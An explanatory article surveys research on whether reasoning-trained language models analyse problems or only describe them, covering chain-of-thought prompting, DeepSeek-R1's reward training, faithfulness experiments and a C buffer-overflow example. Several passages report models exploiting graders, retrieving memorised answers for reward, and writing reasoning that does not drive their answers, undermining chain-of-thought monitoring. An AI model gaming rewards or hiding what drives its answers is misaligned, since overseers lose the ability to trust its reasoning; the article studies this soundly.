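# Whether language models trained to reason analyse problems step by step or only describe them

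## What are prompted and trained reasoning, and what would count as careful analysis?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or the model's written reasoning. Some models write steps because a prompt asks for them. Others, known as reasoning-trained models, do so because their developers trained them further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write at length before answering. Either way, the text reads like a person working through a problem, but it is less clear whether the steps lead to the answer. They may instead describe the visible features of the problem and defend an answer the model reached some other way. The difference matters when a model judges whether code has a security flaw or whether a request is dangerous, and nobody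 can quickly check the verdict.

### How a model writes, and why its own text can help it

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end. The model then runs again on the longer text, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

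A model can do only a limited amount of computation in each round. Researchers call this limit the model's depth, and a hard problem can exceed it (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The model can work around the limit by writing down intermediate results, because each one becomes input to every later round and doesn't have to be worked out again.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answers at once gives 27, but when it writes out the steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, it gets the right answer. By the time it reaches the addition, it has already written the 3.

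Earlier text can affect later text, but it need not. Let q be the question, r the written reasoning and a an answer. The model computes P(a | q, r), the probability of that answer given both the question and the reasoning. If this probability changes when r changes, the answer depends at least partly on the reasoning. If it stays the same whatever r contains, the reasoning has no effect on the answer. This is possible because the question stays in the input, so the model can always work from it directly.

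Models also vary in how much they can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models and some architecture changes to stronger reasoning with no written steps. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that fits more computation into each round. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim took this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

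### Reasoning on request

Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Prompts already commonly included a few example questions with their answers, so that the model would continue the pattern. The team added handwritten steps leading to each answer, using eight examples for most of their arithmetic tests, and did not change the model itself. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose, but only in very large models. Smaller models produced what the team called "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and did worse than when they answered directly.

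Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. The models did about as well as with no reasoning when the examples put the reasoning after the answer, or replaced it with a row of dots. For these models and problems, the steps helped only when they came before the answer and had meaningful content. The researchers then read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, one of Google's models, to correct answers. The logic and arithmetic were sound in 48, and the other two reached the right number by coincidence. That is a good record, but the problems were school arithmetic, and a sound chain of thought is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. The researchers described a full account of the computations behind an answer as an open question.

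A few months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write a response. They then gave the model the question and its response, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took what it wrote next as the answer. This procedure makes the role of the text unusually clear, because the second prompt contains the reasoning the model wrote in response to the first.

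### Reasoning by training

By then, OpenAI was working on models that would reason step by step without being asked. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The company released a preview of the resulting model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and its performance kept improving with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

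In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version whose reward depended on a correct final answer in the required format, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning before it. Other developers also moved towards trained reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it described the model as its last without a chain of thought.

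By late 2026, the strongest models normally reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its reasoning models as trained to produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, and users of Astra cannot switch this off. Reasoning is also always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The prompts of 2022 are mostly obsolete for such models, but the experiments that used them are still useful because they compare the same model with and without written steps.

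To make its distilled reasoning models, DeepSeek trained smaller models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, to imitate R1's output, using about 800,000 samples. These student models did not go through reinforcement learning themselves, as the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes clear. A student can therefore copy the look of R1's reasoning directly, however much of the substance it learns. Anyone can download these models and inspect every token, which makes them convenient to experiment on. But the researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* all accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

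Commercial models usually have a reasoning effort setting or budget that controls how much the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists levels from "low" to "max", with "none" available only on some of the smaller models. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude also decides how much to reason on each request. In Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort also means that the model reads more files and runs more checks, so if it finds more flaws, the longer reasoning may not be the cause.

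Users seldom see a model's raw reasoning. With o1, OpenAI decided to hide it and show a model-generated summary instead. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the raw text usable for monitoring, which would work only "assuming it is faithful and legible". Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold raw chains of thought. According to Docker, a maker of developer tools, newer Claude models hide even the summary unless the customer's software requests it. Customers who judge a commercial model's reasoning are therefore usually judging a summary, which may be less precise or more orderly than the reasoning itself.

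### One flaw, three answers

A short function in the programming language C shows what a careful analysis has to get right. Suppose `data` and `len` both come from a network message that a stranger can write.

```c
void store(const char *data, int len) {
    char buf[64];
    if (len > 64)
        return;
    memcpy(buf, data, len);
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

The function sets aside a 64-byte buffer, stops if the stated length is more than 64, and otherwise copies that many bytes into the buffer. The check misses negative lengths, which are possible because `len` is an `int`, a signed number. A length of −1 passes because it is not greater than 64. The copying routine, `memcpy`, takes an unsigned count, which cannot be negative, so C converts the −1. On an ordinary 64-bit machine it becomes 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 18 quintillion. The copy then runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites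 the memory beyond it, which at best crashes the program.

Three hypothetical models are asked whether the function is vulnerable. The first writes that it copies user data into a fixed buffer and may overflow, and answers "vulnerable". This answer is correct only by luck, because the same explanation would fit almost any function that calls `memcpy`. The second writes that the code checks the length before copying, and answers "safe". The check does exist, but the model doesn't work out which values it blocks. The third traces −1 through the comparison, the conversion and the copy, and answers "vulnerable".

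Then a programmer fixes the check to read `if (len < 0 || len > 64)`. The function now returns early for a length of −1, and every length it accepts fits the buffer.

| What the model writes | Verdict on the flawed code | Verdict on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| "Copies user data, may overflow" | Vulnerable (right) | Vulnerable (wrong) |
| "The code checks the length" | Safe (wrong) | Safe (right) |
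| Follows the value −1 through | Vulnerable (right) | Safe (right) |

Only the third text, the analysis, leads to a different verdict on the new code. The other two are equally true of both versions, so each supports the same verdict on both and is right about only one. If the models had seen only the flawed version, the first text would have looked as good as the analysis.

The first two texts are surface description because they name visible features of the problem without working out what follows from them. Careful analysis uses the facts that settle the question, draws valid consequences from them and bases the answer on those consequences. A text's length is a poor guide to whether it does this. The single line "A `len` of −1 passes the check and `memcpy` reads it as huge" contains all the necessary analysis, whereas a model could write a page about buffers, untrusted input and the dangers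 of `memcpy` without trying a single value.

### Four tests

The example suggests four questions to put to any piece of written reasoning.

One test of careful analysis is whether the text uses the facts that decide the answer. Here those are the signed length, the check with no lower limit and the unsigned count. A text that omits them may still reach the right verdict, but it gives no grounds for it. A reader can apply this test just by reading the text, but must already know what the flaw is.

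Reading the reasoning cannot show whether the answer depends on it, because a model might reach its verdict on seeing the word `memcpy` and write the −1 analysis afterwards as a formality. An experimenter has to intervene, for instance by editing the text to claim that −1 fails the check and then letting the model continue. If the verdict switches to "safe", it evidently depended on the edited step. An unchanged verdict is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step or may have caught the error and gone back to the code.

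One sign of careful analysis is that the verdict stays the same after irrelevant changes to the code and responds to relevant ones. Renaming `len` to `n` should not change the verdict, and neither should adding a comment that calls the input trusted. Adding `len < 0` to the check should reverse the verdict. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would pass a test made only of irrelevant changes.

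When software samples a model's tokens at random, the same prompt can produce the −1 analysis on one attempt and "the code checks the length" on the next. A single good transcript shows that the model can produce the analysis, but it is little evidence of how often the model will, which someone relying on the verdict needs to know.

### Faithful and correct are different things

Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. A model that answers "safe" because it saw a length check, and says so, is faithful even though its answer is wrong. Another model might have seen the same function labelled as vulnerable in its training data and answer from that association, while writing a flawless explanation of the −1 case. Its reasoning would be correct but unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell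 from the text alone.

A model can also write visibly wrong steps and still give the right answer, as in the two LaMDA chains of thought that were correct by chance. Quanta Magazine describes a later case from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which a model trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. A right answer therefore does not guarantee that the steps before it are valid, but this case does not show what produced the answer.

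Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that training models to reason makes them more accurate, and says a black box may be good enough where people can verify its results. Where they can't, she argues, "you want the right answer for the right reason". Security work includes both cases. A tester can call the C function with a length of −1 and watch it crash, but no equivalent test shows whether a stranger's request is harmful.

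## What does training a model to reason reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depends only on the final answer. This training is therefore more likely to produce careful analysis when careful steps reach the right answer much more often than guesses, shortcuts and remembered answers do.

### The training loop

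DeepSeek used this method to turn a base model, which had learned only to continue text, into R1-Zero, the first version of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of training had four stages:

1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions. A fixed prompt told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
2. A program checked every answer. In mathematics it compared the answer with a known solution, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did the required format.
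3. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question. This comparison gave the attempt a score, its advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusted the model so that attempts with a positive advantage became more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Built-in limits kept the model from changing too much at once.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these rounds. It decided against having a second neural network grade the reasoning itself, because such graders cost more to run and retrain, and models learn to exploit the graders' weaknesses in long training runs.

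For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them give the right answer, one by sound steps and one by a guess. All eight have the required format, so only correctness separates them. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

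| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| Guess, right answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| Sound steps until a slip in the last line, wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 |
| Five other attempts, wrong answers | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the guess gets as much credit as the derivation, and the careful attempt with a late slip gets the same penalty as nonsense. If the guess had been the only success, its advantage would have been larger, at +2.65, because the formula weights rare successes more heavily. If all eight attempts had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group, however bad some of the reasoning was.

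*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the training method "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, 2026) found that models can get the reward by retrieving an answer from memory instead of working it out, which undermines the development of reasoning.

Over many attempts, training can still favour careful reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, when groups are large, attempts with sound reasoning have a positive advantage on average and attempts with unsound reasoning have a negative one. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to end in the right answer. Training should then make sound reasoning more common, even though no one checks it.

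Training favours sound reasoning less strongly when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly in a quarter of its attempts, and those attempts reach the right answer 80% of the time (α = 0.8). If unsound reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, sound attempts receive an average normalised reward of +0.94 and unsound ones −0.31. On a yes-or-no question, where unsound reasoning can succeed half the time by chance, the averages shrink to +0.46 and −0.15. The mix of problems also matters. If every function in the training set were flawed, a model would earn full reward for answering "vulnerable" whenever the code contained `memcpy`.

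### What R1-Zero learned to write

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek had not asked for length. Accuracy and length both jumped after about 8,200 rounds, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, so the model evidently used the extra room.

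The content of the reasoning changed too. R1-Zero began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and said it had reached an "aha moment". In the published excerpt, it then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it had at the start of its first attempt. Backtracking like this may lead to a correction, but the words "aha moment" don't by themselves show that the model found a mistake.

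Rewarding correct answers did not make R1-Zero's reasoning easy to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and later added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) studied the finished R1 model and found a "sweet spot" of reasoning length, beyond which longer reasoning could make its performance worse. The model also tended to ruminate, repeatedly returning to ways of framing the problem that it had already explored, which kept it from trying others.

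### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k tries is right. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

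Yue and colleagues compared models trained to reason with the base models they came from. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. The researchers concluded that training had concentrated the model on solutions it could already produce and had made some others too rare to find.

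To check whether the base model's late successes were luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had written at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model had done so for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess will rarely pass a whole set of tests.

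Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k still gives too much credit to bad reasoning. They proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. There were too many attempts to read by hand, so they used a smaller reasoning model as the judge and checked part of its work. Their result depends on that judge recognising invalid steps, whereas Yue and colleagues relied on human readers but covered only a few dozen problems. The two findings are compatible in one respect, since a base model may be able to produce a valid solution to most problems but do so much less often than its trained version.

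Others have found signs of new ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which, after reinforcement learning, models produced solutions that were absent from the base model. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds "Beyond the Base Model", a direct answer to Yue and colleagues. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes a middle position in its title, using "thinking models" to mean models trained to reason.

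For the models that Yue and colleagues tested, there is a strong case that training made them more likely to reach solutions they could already find. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained fairly briefly, and the study left open whether much more training would change the result. Distillation had a different effect. A model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of tries, so imitating R1 had given it solutions it could not find before.

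Even if training only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, it may still make careful analysis more common. A user who asks once benefits when sound solutions become common instead of rare. But the same process can also make successful shortcuts more common.

### The behaviours that training amplifies

Reasoning-trained models look more careful than other models because they express doubt, consider alternatives and correct their steps. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether these habits are associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 responses on six benchmarks from 15 open models, about half of them reasoning-trained, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark which of nine behaviours each response contained.

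Training amplified three of the nine behaviours. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning-trained models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3–15% of the comparison models'. Testing alternative hypotheses and expressing doubt increased similarly. On two of the text benchmarks, both kinds of model broke most problems into explicit steps, so planning hardly differed.

For each behaviour, Nyandwi and colleagues then computed its "lift": the accuracy of responses that contain the behaviour minus the accuracy of those that don't. The text benchmarks gave these results:

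| Behaviour | More common after reasoning training? | Lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | No | +79.6 |
| Self-correction | Yes | +12.4 |
| Testing alternative hypotheses | Yes | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | Yes | −13.9 |

The first figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it marked the responses, and confidence looks more misplaced when an answer is known to be wrong. The low figures are hard to interpret because models express more doubt on harder questions, which they also get wrong more often. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had one small model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In the model's reasoning-trained version, attempts with self-correction were 27 percentage points more accurate than attempts without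 it, while doubt made almost no difference.

Self-correction seems to help, mainly by rescuing attempts that have gone wrong. On mathematics problems, the reasoning-trained models reached the right answer in 41% of the responses that contained a detected failure, against 18% for the comparison models. On a test of logical reasoning, they did so in only 11%, against 25% for the comparison models. These results are correlations from models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The phrases "wait" and "I'm not sure" became more common but did not reliably accompany correct answers, so they are not a dependable sign of good analysis.

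### Do correct-answer rewards tie the steps to the answer?

If a model can reach an answer without using its written steps, rewarding the answer doesn't train it to use them. Experiments on whether this happens have had mixed results, partly because they use different definitions of faithfulness.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It counted a case as faithful if the text stayed consistent from reasoning to answer, both with and without the planted argument, and if the argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The paper compared 7-billion-parameter models trained only to imitate worked examples with versions that then went through reinforcement learning. The share of faithful cases was lower after reinforcement learning, falling from 60% to 46% in the MiMo family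 and from 61% to 51% in the Olmo family.

Part of this fall may reflect a strength. Under the definition, a model that spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because the argument did not change its conclusion. But Han and colleagues report that in most failures the text became inconsistent. For example, a model might follow the flawed argument and then give a different answer without explaining the change, which misleads the reader. Reinforcement learning also does not explain the whole fall, because a MiMo model trained with it directly from the base model scored 59%, about the same as before.

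Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, added hints to questions and had a second model read the reasoning to detect the hints' influence. The second model's score was the share of influenced cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so catching 80% and clearing 70% would give 0.56. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models that already wrote long reasoning, and the score usually rose early in training. The best gain in the first 300 rounds averaged 0.17 when the training data consisted of instructions with checkable requirements, 0.15 with a mixture of all subjects and 0.06 with science alone. Random variation inflates these figures because they compare the starting score with the best later one. After round 300, further training on mathematics lowered the score slightly.

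A model can do well on this test without relying more on its reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models' answers tended to draw more on the question and less on the reasoning, judging by how much weight the models internally gave each part of the text. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". In the larger of their two models, though, the monitorability score rose along with a measure of how closely the answer followed edits to the end of the reasoning.

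Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, then cut its reasoning off at each token and measured how likely it already was to give its final answer. If the answer was as likely at the start as at the end, the written steps had made no difference. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it finished close to zero.

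| | Han and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made by the researchers | Plant a flawed argument in the reasoning | Add a hint to the question | Cut the reasoning short |
| What scores well | Consistent text that the argument can sway | Reasoning that exposes the hint's influence | An answer that becomes likely only as the steps proceed |
| Training | Developers' own, on released 7-billion-parameter models | Mathematics, code, science, instructions or a mixture | One kind of puzzle at a time |
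| Effect of rewarding results | Fell by 14 and 10 points | Mostly rose early, then levelled off or fell | Fell on 19 of 40 tasks |

The first measure can fall while the second rises, because a model can mention a hint more openly and also become more likely to repair a flawed argument without saying so.

Smaller reports are also mixed. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that unfaithful steps behind correct answers became more common when small models were trained on results alone. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a general decline in faithfulness in models that handle images. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an early improvement that levels off, similar to what Xiong and colleagues found. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning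 was the best predictor of whether a model needed its written steps, though some models from two developers were exceptions.

Yu and colleagues offer the best explanation for the variety, which is that some tasks don't require written reasoning. They trained a second set of models to answer directly. These models did about as well as the reasoning models on tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to use. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 percentage points more accurate on average. In geometry, models learned to write out slopes, line equations and a final intersection. On puzzles that ask for a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to surface description, such as a general plan or a partial restatement of the task, which nothing in the reward discouraged.

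The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how the model reasons beforehand. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the model's answers had come to depend little on its reasoning steps, and first showed the model 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning, its answers depended much more on the reasoning and were more accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly links poor generalisation to reasoning that already failed to support the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and reports that training on explicit reasoning beforehand helps.

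Developers can also directly reward the link between a model's reasoning steps and its answer. Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, or for reasoning from which another model could recover the answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks that the model almost never got right at the start, because it gave the model no new information about how to solve them.

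## When does reasoning improve answers, and how evenly?

Written reasoning raises accuracy most on problems that need a chain of exact intermediate results, such as mathematics problems. Models trained to reason also improve on some other kinds of problems. Reasoning makes no difference on many simpler tasks and lowers accuracy on a few. Even where average accuracy improves, a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

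### What prompted steps add

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. Asking models to reason in steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

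The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same split. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. Suppose Courtney says 48 people were at a party, overstating the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is calculating the answer, 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a small program, then either answer at once, work through the program in text, or pass it to software to run. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Models did better when they worked through the program, and in most settings the software did better still. Prompted steps therefore seem to help mainly by helping the model keep track of a calculation.

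Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into an agreed formal system. Following −1 through the C function is symbolic because the rules of C determine every result, while deciding whether a stranger's request is harmful is not. Based on their findings, we would expect written steps to help more with the code than with the request, at least in models that reason only when asked.

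A year later, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether the prompt was still worth using (*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, 2025). They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and put each question to eight models 25 times under each prompt. One prompt demanded only the answer, and another said "Think step by step."

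Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Responses took 35–600% (about 5 to 15 seconds) longer. Accuracy changed little for the three reasoning-trained models. o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, while responses took 20–80% (10 to 20 seconds) longer. These three already reason before they answer, so the test measured the effect of asking them to reason again, not the effect of their training.

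### The same model with and without reasoning

Some models have a switch that turns their trained reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six such models in *Thinking Inertia*. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-32B, when it was told to give only the answer, when it was asked to think step by step with the switch off, and when the switch was on.

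| Questions | Answer only | Prompted steps | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 89.7% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several steps) | 72.1% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 80.6% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 57.8% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 44.4% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 66.1% | 72.5% | 59.1% |

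Reasoning helped most on the word problems, where accuracy more than doubled when the model could write steps. It rose about as much whether a prompt or the switch produced them. Reasoning made no difference on BoolQ. StrategyQA questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, take some inference but no calculation. Trained reasoning raised accuracy on them by about nine points and the prompt by fewer than four, which suggests that training can help where prompting does little.

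The bottom row is misleading for two reasons. When told to give only the answer, the model did so on just 27% of the MATH problems and wrote extra text on the others. With trained reasoning on, it had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which was probably too few. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3-4B used an average of 4,680 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 such problems, and that reasoning raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 92.0%. Under the 4,096-token limit, Lei and colleagues found that this model did worse with reasoning on (55.3%) than off (69.1%).

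Switching reasoning off also doesn't stop a model from writing steps. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the six models still wrote at least one explicit inference in 99.7% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems, 46% of those to multiple-choice questions and 5% of those to yes-or-no questions. When Lei and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to give only the answer, its accuracy fell by a further 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 on MATH. Comparing accuracy with reasoning on and off can therefore understate how much a model depends on written steps.

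The format of a question also affects how often a model reasons explicitly. The team took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them so that Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The share of responses with an explicit inference fell from 87% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, although a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. "Is this code vulnerable?" is also a yes-or-no question, so a model with reasoning off may well answer it without visible analysis.

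Trained reasoning can greatly improve accuracy on difficult problems. In the *Path-Lock Expert* tests, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.7% to 61.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 42.8% to 53.1% on GPQA Diamond.

Larger models also gained from reasoning on a task far from textbook mathematics. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models images and measurements from 1,500 telescope alerts and asked them to sort the alerts into five categories, such as supernova, asteroid and false alarm. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted 60.6% correctly with reasoning and 48.9% without, and GPT-5.4 sorted 51.1% and 43.7% correctly. Reasoning barely helped Claude separate real objects from false alarms (86.6% against 85.2%), but it helped much more with the next decision, whether an object lay inside or outside the solar system (81.6% against 70.9%).

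Reasoning helps little or not at all on other tasks. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and took 3 to 21 times as long. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but on simpler judgements of sentiment it did worse than direct answering in 36–57% of cases.

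*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models treat sources containing either valid or impossible statistics. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B treated the two kinds of source almost identically, with reasoning on or off. More reasoning does not help a model catch such errors if it never checks the statistics.

### Where reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning sometimes lowers a model's score only because the model runs out of space to finish. In the astronomy test, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 22.3% without reasoning and 8.4% with it, because its reasoning was often cut off before it reached an answer. Guessing among the five equally common categories would have scored 20%.

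*StemBind* (2026) rules out that explanation for another kind of problem, abstract visual puzzles in which a model must find a rule and apply it to particular figures. The study compared ten matched pairs of direct and reasoning runs and allowed every response 32,768 tokens, enough that the limit could not account for the results. With reasoning, one of the three scores rose in nine of the ten pairs, but the other two fell in all ten. The paper concludes that longer reasoning does not reliably fix a model's failure to connect a rule to the case in front of it. It does not claim that reasoning is useless in general.

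On very easy tasks, the extra text from reasoning may create more chances for mistakes. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome test and left Gemma4-31B about the same. The paper attributes this to reasoning adding variation in format to tasks the models can already do almost perfectly.

But difficulty alone does not predict whether reasoning will help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what one person believes that another believes. Slow reasoning hurt performance on the most complex of these questions, while more reasoning effort made no difference on simpler ones. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for emotions and sentiment.

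The type of thinking a task needs may better predict whether reasoning helps. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) argues that chain of thought can hurt performance on tasks where deliberation also makes people do worse. Nyandwi and colleagues similarly suggest that models without reasoning training can do better on tasks that only require recognising a logical form quickly. Reasoning can also change how a model interprets the question. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), it makes models take "some" and "or" literally, so they no longer take "Some of the files are infected" to imply that others are clean. This reading is correct in formal logic but often isn't what the speaker meant.

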